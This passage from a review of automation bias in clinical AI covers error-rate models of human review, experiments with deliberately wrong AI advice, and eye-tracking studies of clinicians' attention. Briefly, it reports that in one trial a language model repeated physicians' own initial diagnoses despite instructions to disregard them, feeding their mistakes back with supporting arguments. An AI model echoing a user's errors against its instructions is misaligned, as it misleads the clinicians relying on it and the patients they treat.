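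The biggest simplification is that every error counts the same. Suppose each error by the software is a missed collapsed lung, and each wrong override leads only to an unnecessary scan. If a miss is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, the software alone in the second case causes 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm. With review, the total falls to 80 × 10 + 99 = 899, even though the number of errors still rises. Review reduces total harm in this case if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as an unnecessary scan.

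The radiologist's override can also be the dangerous error, as when she dismisses a cancer that the software correctly marked. A hospital therefore has to know *c* and *w* separately for positive and negative results before it can tell whether review protects patients.

### What follows for the middle levels

At Level 2 on the council's scale, the radiologist reviews every output. At Level 3, the software acts and she opens only some of the images. If she opens a random share *s*, the benefit of her review shrinks in proportion:

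combined error = *e* − *s*[*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*]

A much better checker might correct 80% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, she lowers the error rate to about 2% by reviewing every image. If she reviews only one image in ten, the rate falls only to about 4.7%, because she never sees most of the errors.

The theory predicts that *c* will also fall, because a supervisor takes in information passively, rarely sees errors and has other work competing for her attention. At the middle levels, she is therefore unlikely to open the right image, and less likely to notice the mistake if she does. A hospital that moves a product from Level 2 to Level 3 should not assume that it keeps most of the protection of human approval.

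Supervision is more likely to help if the radiologist reviews only the images the software is most likely to have wrong. Suppose software with a 1% error rate flags a tenth of its outputs as doubtful, and half its errors are among them. The error rate in that group is then 5%, so the radiologist needs a ratio of *c* to *w* above 19 instead of 99. The radiologist doesn't see the other half of the errors.

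The council's levels may also put the dividing line in the wrong place. Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off where automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. Software that marks a nodule and software that recommends a drug dose can both be at Level 2, because a clinician approves the output of each, but only the dosing software selects an action.

The research does not show that a middle level of automation is the safest compromise. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, and they rejected the simple advice to prefer medium levels. A higher level could harm fewer patients overall if the software rarely fails, the routine benefit is large, and someone can do the work when the software stops.

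Most of the data behind these predictions come from aviation, process control and laboratory tasks, so applying them to clinicians is an extrapolation. Wickens and colleagues use surgical navigation to illustrate what the lumberjack effect would predict, not as evidence for it. The meta-analysis measured performance after a complete breakdown, when operators had to do the whole task by hand. That matches an outage in a radiology department more closely than it matches software that files a wrong report with no sign that anything has failed. For wrong reports, the values of *c* have to come from experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice.

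## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

To measure how many of a system's errors clinicians correct, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. In ordinary practice, they may not find out for months, if ever. In experiments, they therefore use cases with known answers, attach correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, and record what clinicians decide.

A complete experiment tests clinicians with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice. Without the no-advice condition, researchers can't tell how many errors the wrong advice caused. Suppose radiologists misread 60 of 100 difficult X-rays when the software gives the wrong answer. If they would have misread 55 of the same X-rays without the software, the wrong advice caused 5 extra errors. If they would have misread only 10, it caused 50.

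Some experiments have no group working without AI. Qazi and colleagues, in *Trust or Verify?*, enrolled 50 participants in a randomised trial that began in June 2025. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with physicians who receive error-free ones. This isolates the effect of the errors, but the gap between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. A doctor in the first group could score well below one in the second and still do better than she would have alone.

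The way researchers score answers can lead them to overestimate automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, doctors in specialist training saw a numerical risk estimate and a written interpretation from an AI. The researchers counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so a trainee who would have made the same mistake unaided would also count as biased.

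A better design randomizes which clinicians get any advice at all. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial that did this at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan in January 2021. Half of the 22 physicians read 16 written cases alone, and the other half read them with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list omitted the right diagnosis for eight of the cases. According to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, each physician had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses.

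This trial's weakness is its small size. Eleven physicians and eight cases give 88 answers for each condition. If about half the answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of 88 extends roughly 15 percentage points either way. Answers from the same physician also tend to be similar, and accounting for this would widen the interval. The trial could easily have missed a moderately harmful effect.

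### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

Researchers studied wrong advice from computers long before language models, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the subject in 2012. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites their review as evidence that clinicians defer to incorrect recommendations. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions an electronic prescribing experiment in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall. False alerts can lead to commission errors, in which clinicians act on wrong advice, and missing alerts can lead to omission errors, in which they fail to act when they should.

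*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category in BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

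| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias in these cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Rating a mammogram too high can lead to further tests for a healthy woman, and rating it too low can leave a cancer untreated.

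The very large differences in the table don't measure the harm from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the correct suggestions helped at all, the radiologists' unaided accuracy was below 80%, and wrong suggestions lowered it by less than the table implies. The percentages also count only the exact category as correct. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that the image looks benign, so confusing them may not change a patient's care.

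Wrong suggestions can also cause omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes an experiment in which the AI classed mammograms with cancer as normal (false negatives). The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%.

A smaller experiment looked at the opposite mistake and did include a comparison without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false positives on harmless features, such as an artery that divides and rejoins.

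Inexperienced readers rated these false-positive scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers conflicts with the mammography experiment, in which experts also did badly. However, difficult images may partly explain the mammography figures, and 30 readings from a few experts are too few to rule out a moderate effect in this experiment. Readers rated their suspicion on a scale, so some who no longer called a scan unremarkable may have had only slight doubts.

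### How many errors wrong advice adds

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each was asked to assess nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

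The first two cases came without AI and set the baseline, according to The Hospitalist. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In one example of bias described by Michigan Engineering, the researchers had trained a model to predict a patient's age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. The model therefore treated signs of ageing, such as low bone density, as signs of infection.

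Without AI, participants made 73.0% of the judgements correctly. From that baseline, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. In 100 judgements, clinicians would therefore make 27 errors on their own and about 38 with biased advice. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 7 to 16 errors.

Most of those 38 errors would therefore have happened anyway. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only biased advice, a reader could have blamed the AI for three times as many errors as it added. The 11 is also a net figure, because the AI may have led some clinicians to correct a mistake and others to make a new one. These errors are in individual judgements, and clinicians made three per patient, one for each disease. If the biased model misled them about only one of the three diseases in a case, the effect on that disease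 would be larger than the average.

The next table shows the increase in errors over the unaided baseline for the two experiments that had one. For the brain scans, an error is any rating other than "unremarkable" on a scan with a false-positive mark.

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong or biased advice | Extra errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, no explanations | 73.0% | 61.7% | 11 |
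| Hospital clinicians, with explanations | 73.0% | 63.9% | 9 |
| Brain-scan readers, inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 40 |
| Brain-scan readers, moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 13 |
| Brain-scan readers, very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |

In the hospital experiment, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered scores after this baseline. This probably had little effect, because participants also saw the standard model's predictions after the baseline and still improved. The 14.2-point gap between standard and biased advice comes only from the later cases, so putting the baseline first can't explain it.

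### Explanations of wrong advice

If clinicians could see why a model reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 226 participants to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each explanation was a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that highlighted the areas the prediction was based on.

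The overlay for the model that had learned to predict age highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so the overlay showed that the model had based its prediction on irrelevant parts of the image. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Participants who saw explanations lost 9.1 points under biased advice, compared with 11.3 for those who did not. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their results are compatible with explanations making it slightly worse or preventing more than half of it. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would do worse with the biased model than with no AI.

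Explanations don't seem to add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

These results concern highlighted images, where the clinician has to work out what the highlighting means. A written reason would be easier to understand, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a related problem in pathology, where an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases. Those are the cases where a clinician has the least basis for rejecting a plausible explanation.

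### Language models and the order of advice

Language models write fluently and can sound certain when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that this strengthens automation bias, but says the studies it identified had not tested the idea directly. To test it, researchers would have to give one group of clinicians a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis in a confident paragraph.

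*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the doctor or a language model should go first. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who had one hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they proposed diagnoses, gave evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and suggested next steps.

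In the AI-first group, a physician pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, she first wrote her answers using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site. She then pasted them into the system with the case and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could compare the two analyses and critique each diagnosis.

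| Condition | Average score | Difference from ordinary resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The AI-first and AI-second groups did not differ significantly overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Someone worried about automation bias might have expected the AI-second group to score higher, because a physician who has already committed to an answer should be harder to mislead.

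The likely reason is that following the AI was usually a good idea. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians. Everett and colleagues suggest that advice is more persuasive when it comes before physicians have formed their own view. If so, showing the AI's advice first would help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so their results don't show which order is safer when the AI is mistaken.

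Even without planted errors, some physicians did worse after they consulted the AI. In the AI-second group, the researchers compared each physician's answers before and after. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Most of the declines were by one point out of four. It is unclear from the scores whether any of them would have harmed a patient.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician could influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of AI-first cases and 48% of AI-second cases, even though the AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who asks such a system for a second opinion may receive her own mistake back with supporting arguments, which would make her more confident in it.

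The trial was small and exploratory. The researchers randomised sessions of up to five people, which left 43 physicians in one group and 27 in the other. They recruited in the winter of 2024–25, and a current model would probably make fewer errors on these cases. The trial cannot show whether physicians would be better or worse at noticing the errors that remain.

### When clinicians reject correct advice

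A clinician can also lose the benefit of a good system by ignoring it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

The mammography experiment offers evidence of both. When the suggested category was correct, radiologists still gave a different one about 18% to 20% of the time. The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. If those averages hold for these 28, inexperienced readers got about 25 of the 40 right, and very experienced readers between 28 and 29. So the inexperienced group would have done better by accepting every suggestion, even though 30% were wrong, because they corrected too few wrong suggestions to make up for the correct ones they overrode.

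Aversion may not explain all of these overrides. Two competent radiologists can disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories without any distrust of software.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model along with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access could have gained more from it than they did.

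The physicians had to write their own questions to the model, and some may never have obtained its best answer, so we can't conclude that they saw better answers and dismissed them. Everett and colleagues used the same cases with a system that structured the exchange, and their physicians gained 7 to 10 points. Their participants also had more experience with such tools, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Both differences suggest that poor use of the model explains part of the result.

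A much larger experiment also found a gap between assisted physicians and the AI alone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment strategies for difficult cases. Each physician did three cases unaided (average score 53 out of 100), three with reference material (61) and three with an AI system (66). The AI's own strategies scored about 19 points higher than those the physicians wrote with its help.

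The score measured how fully a strategy covered requirements that a panel of specialists set, so a physician could lose points for leaving something unsaid. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The experiment is therefore better evidence that physicians did not use all of the AI's output than that they made worse decisions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined trials of this kind in a meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend that future trials prioritize measures of safety and error, which would make results like those of Jabbour and colleagues easier to compare.

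### Weighing the harm against the gain

Wrong advice did more damage per judgement in the hospital experiment than standard advice did good. A hospital also needs to know how often the advice is wrong. Let *q* be the share of judgements in which clinicians receive biased advice, with standard advice for the rest. The average change in accuracy is:

2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q* percentage points

The average effect is zero when *q*, the share of advice that is biased, is about 20%. If *q* is 5%, clinicians gain about 2.2 points on average. If it is 30%, the rate of planted errors in the mammography experiment, they lose about 1.4 points. With explanations, clinicians gained 4.4 points from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased one, so the average effect is zero when *q* is about a third.

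The calculation is rough because the standard model's 2.9 points already include the effect of its own mistakes. The calculation also assumes that clinicians respond to a biased prediction the same way no matter how rare such predictions are.

An average gain can hide a loss for particular patients. For example, a model that mistakes signs of age for pneumonia will mislead clinicians mainly about older people, so a hospital using it could become more accurate overall while giving its oldest patients worse diagnoses than before. The calculation also counts every error equally, as the combined-error formula does.

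Other research is more favourable to correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the baseline. The factor of ten is more likely a ratio of odds than of probabilities, because a tenfold rise in probability would require participants to have been right no more than 10% of the time without help. For someone with an even chance of being right, multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

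### From the experiment to the hospital

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a tool that a hospital would knowingly keep using. It was wrong for 12 of 40 cases in the mammogram experiment and for half of the cases in the Japanese trial, and half of the AI predictions in the hospital experiment came from the biased model. Researchers need many errors because each participant reads only a few cases. A deployed tool that is wrong once in 100 cases would cause much less total harm through wrong advice than one that is wrong as often as the AI in these experiments.

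But each error could do more harm. A radiologist who notices several bad suggestions in an hour has reason to become suspicious, but after 500 good suggestions in a row they have reason to relax, as research on complacency predicts. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment only weakly reproduce this effect, so the experiment may have underestimated how often a long-term user would accept a wrong category.

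The mix of patients is often artificial too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effects of high cancer prevalence and a commercial AI system on breast radiologists. Half of their mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas nearly all the women in a real screening programme are healthy. A radiologist who sees cancer in half the images may look harder at each one and may also find a false alarm more believable.

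Mistakes on written cases don't harm a patient, so participants may think less carefully than they would at work, which would make the AI seem more harmful than it is. They also can't correct a first mistake by re-examining the patient, ordering another test or changing their minds the next morning. On the other hand, they don't have a waiting room full of other patients, which could make the AI seem less harmful than it is. The experiments alone can't show which of these effects is stronger.

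Some researchers have tried to make the task more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in an intensive-care room. They examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs when a nurse asked them to. An AI gave them recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. But most randomised research on language models for diagnosis still uses static written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

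Some evidence suggests that automation bias also occurs when real patients are at stake, and that it can affect their treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites research on computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. This research does not confirm the size of the effect in any experiment.

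Participants may also suspect that the researchers are testing them with bad advice. Everett and colleagues reminded their participants that the AI could make errors, while those in the mammography experiment believed they were using a new product. Suspicion should make people check more, so it would probably lead researchers to underestimate automation bias, but it doesn't seem to eliminate the bias. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

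Together, the experiments are good evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians' decisions worse, especially those of inexperienced clinicians, but they are a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect in a given hospital. For example, the figure of 11 added errors per 100 wrong outputs may not apply to a radiology department's own software, because it comes from other clinicians, another task and an artificial kind of error.

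### Advice that a human approves

Nearly all of these experiments correspond to Level 2 on the Health Sector Coordinating Council's scale, because the participant sees every case and has to give an answer. At Level 3, a supervisor could fail to open the right case, and none of the results above measure that error.

If the theory of supervision is right, the experiments also overestimate how many errors a supervising clinician would correct in the cases she does open. This is an inference, because research at the higher levels of autonomy is scarce. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2023 review of AI for medication in primary care that found no studies of more autonomous systems.

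There appears to be only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug against graft-versus-host disease, a complication in which transplanted donor cells attack the patient's body. A physician could veto the prescription. To learn how well such a veto protects patients, researchers would have to insert deliberately wrong prescriptions, with safeguards to stop them from reaching anyone, and count how many the physician cancelled in time.

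## Studies of clinicians' attention and situational awareness

When software classes a chest X-ray as normal but the patient has a small collapsed lung, a radiologist might wrongly agree for different reasons. She may never have looked at the edge of the lung where the air had collected, she may have looked there without recognising the air, or she may have noticed something odd and decided that the software was probably right. Researchers who plant errors in experiments record the same wrong answer in each case, but the remedies differ. A reminder to search the whole image might help a radiologist who never looked at the edge, but it would not help one who noticed something odd and deferred to the software.

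Clinicians can miss an abnormality even when they look at it. In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, seven trainees and four medical students searched for polyps (growths in the bowel) without AI while a device tracked their eyes. The study classed a missed polyp as a "gaze error" if the participant's eyes never rested on it, and as a "cognitive error" if they did but the participant didn't mark it. *The Art of Medicine*, an article on teaching radiology, reports that missed findings frequently lie in parts of the image where the reader's gaze stayed longer.

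Eye tracking alone can't distinguish a radiologist who failed to recognise a collapsed lung from one who recognised it but deferred to the software. To tell the difference, researchers also need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the software's answer.

### Ways to measure attention and awareness

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where the gaze rests, for how long, and how much of the image it covers | Whether the person understood what she saw |
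| Reading time | Time from opening a case to deciding | Whether any time saved was needed for checking |
| Response time | Delay between an unexpected event and a reaction | Whether a slow person failed to notice or was working out what to do |
| Answers before and after advice | How far the advice moved the decision | Why it moved |
| Questions during a paused simulation | What the person knows at that moment | Whether she would act on it in time |

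Only questioning participants measures situational awareness directly. Endsley's method for this is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experts list the goals of a task and what a person must know to meet them, then use the list to write questions about perception, comprehension and projection. Participants answer the questions during a pause in a simulation. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a trial with intensive-care teams, staff answered 13 questions roughly five minutes into one simulated case and 26 questions, split between two pauses, in another.

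Other researchers ask questions while the task continues. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* compares the two methods and warns against inferring awareness from performance, because the two may differ. A doctor can choose the right drug by luck, or understand the situation perfectly and still act too late. The same article cites research in which eye fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, predicted SAGAT scores. Gaze therefore provides some information about awareness but does not measure it directly.

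Complacency is also hard to measure directly, because researchers would first have to work out how much checking is enough.

### Endoscopists who watch for a box

Software for colonoscopy draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 10 novices and 11 experienced staff. Each person watched the videos once with the boxes and once without, three weeks apart, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained one polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms by the software.

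The software drew boxes around polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds. Participants took 2.97 seconds without the boxes and 2.90 seconds with them, so the software's speed gave them no measurable advantage. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants spent time verifying each box, which would mean they were not complacent. But the median number of times they mistook normal tissue for a polyp rose from four to six when they had the boxes.

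Participants also moved their eyes less with AI: in the videos with only false alarms, the median distance their gaze travelled fell from 369 to 330 centimetres. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear and could miss a polyp that the software had not marked. Their experiment couldn't confirm this, because participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without AI. Gaze distance is therefore only an indirect measure of complacency.

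Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to mark were also among the five that unaided participants took longest to find. If the polyps that the software misses altogether are also harder for people to find, endoscopists will catch fewer of them than their average performance suggests.

Some evidence suggests that an endoscopist's gaze affects what she finds. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the gastroenterology association AGA, describes a randomised trial with 400 patients in which some endoscopists received feedback from eye tracking. Those endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% in ordinary colonoscopy. The trial tested gaze feedback rather than polyp-detection software, so it can't show whether the shorter eye movements seen with detection boxes do any harm. Radboud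 University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI )Assisted Polyp Detection* is the registry entry for a completed study of endoscopists' gaze during real procedures on 52 patients, but the results do not appear to have been published.

### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

The simulated sepsis patients mentioned earlier come from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 38 doctors chose doses for each of the six patients, saw an AI recommendation that the researchers had written, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. For two of the patients, the recommendation was a dangerous overdose or underdose.

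Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion. With stop rates of 83% and 29%, a supervisor would reduce the number of wrong doses only if more than about a quarter of the recommendations were unsafe. This calculation is too harsh on the doctors because it gives a needless interruption the same weight as a dangerous overdose, which matters far more.

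The eye tracker worked for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights* and the 2025 paper both report on this group, so they count as one experiment. After the advice appeared, doctors made about 960 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and about 700 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference in fixations on the explanations. Doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

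Festor and colleagues found no outward sign that doctors were trying to work out why the advice was wrong. A more favourable explanation than a lack of scrutiny is that the doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own dose minutes earlier, so they could recognise an extreme dose without a second look. The gaze data fit both explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* found no strong relationship between the number of fixations and how far the advice moved a doctor's dose. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found an explanation also did not correlate with how much they looked at it, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on self-reports.

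In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors decided to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead. They had looked and at least suspected that something was wrong, but they deferred.

The experiment measured visual attention and the final decision, so it provides only indirect evidence about situational awareness. Good decisions were also easier to make than they would be on a ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were not under time pressure, and the researchers told them that the system had not yet been tested prospectively.

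### Reading time and visual search in radiology

A radiologist who spends less time on each image with AI may have dropped unnecessary searches, or she may have stopped checking. Researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring her accuracy on cases that the AI missed, because both look the same when the AI is right.

Eye-tracking studies from 2025 and 2026 show why reading time is hard to interpret. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without an FDA-approved AI system. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes around suspected nodules. The mammography experiment reported by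 AuntMinnie, in which ten readers found fewer cancers when the AI missed them, also used eye tracking.

| Experiment | Reading time | Visual search | Lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | 29.4 seconds without AI, 30.8 with it (not a significant difference) | Gaze covered 11.1% of the breast without AI, 9.5% with it | 81.7% of all cancers without AI, 87.2% with it (not significant) |
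| Matsumoto and colleagues | 4.9 seconds longer with boxes, for correctly marked nodules | Gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, for the same nodules | Of 12 nodules with no box anywhere on the image, one reader found 8 without AI and 2 with it; the others went from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7 |
| AuntMinnie's report | With AI, 25 seconds for images with no marks, 34 for those with four or more | On cancers the AI missed, 0.47 fixations per second without AI, 0.44 with it | 71% of cancers the AI missed without its help, 39% with it |

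Gommers and colleagues describe the change in their radiologists' gaze as a more efficient search. That is a fair reading because the radiologists spent longer on the suspicious area and got better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts. But the overall result depends mostly on cases the AI got right. If an AI missed five of 75 cancers, radiologists could overlook all five and still do better on average than they would without AI.

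As a group, the three readers of chest X-rays read for longer and searched more widely with the boxes, but longer reading does not guarantee an independent search. One reader agreed with the AI in 95% of cases and found only two of the 12 nodules it had left unmarked, yet also spent slightly longer on correctly marked nodules with the boxes than without them. This evidence comes from one reader and 12 images, so any conclusion is tentative. The session with boxes also came first, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain part of the extra time.

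The AuntMinnieEurope opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* uses eye-tracking data to argue that sensitivity fell to 39% because readers searched less when the AI reassured them. The change in gaze seems too small to explain that drop. Fixations per second fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half from its level without AI. The sources also disagree about why the length of each fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnieEurope attributes this to the cancers that the AI missed, but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, attributes it to the AI's false alarms.

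A change in judgement may explain more. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly passed as healthy) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The AI showed a score out of 100 with each mark, and on one such image the scores were only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image without AI, and two did with it. Low scores, like missing marks, may have made readers less willing to call a woman back. The round without AI always came first, so the order could also explain some of the change.

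Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, came closer to measuring whether people check an AI's answers. Their 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong about six of them. Half the participants could open a card that told them where on the image to look. When the AI was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between its answer and the X-ray about 8.5 times per image, compared with 6 times for those without it.

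Participants without the card accepted the wrong answer about 49% of the time. In roughly three-quarters of these cases, they had not zoomed in or inspected the image in any other way the study recorded. This may not reflect complacency, because participants also had no recorded inspection in about two-thirds of the cases where they rejected a wrong answer. They could evidently check an X-ray just by looking at it, so the records understate how much checking took place. Han and colleagues caution that frequent gaze shifts may reflect uncertainty rather than understanding.

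### The missing measurements of situational awareness

None of these six experiments included questions about what clinicians using AI knew about the patient and the system, or what they expected to happen next. Such questions are practical in medicine. Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen (2019), in *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care*, used SAGAT with 24 children's hospital teams in simulated emergencies. *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context*, a scoping review, found that SAGAT was the most common technique in the field. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* describes marked growth in research on the awareness of nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons.

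The closest match to clinical AI is a trial protocol, *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers’ team situational awareness*. The trial tests a digital tool in simulated resuscitation of children, with SAGAT scores as the main outcome, but the protocol does not describe the tool as AI. Direct measurements of situational awareness in clinicians using AI therefore seem very rare or nonexistent, although a systematic search might find some.

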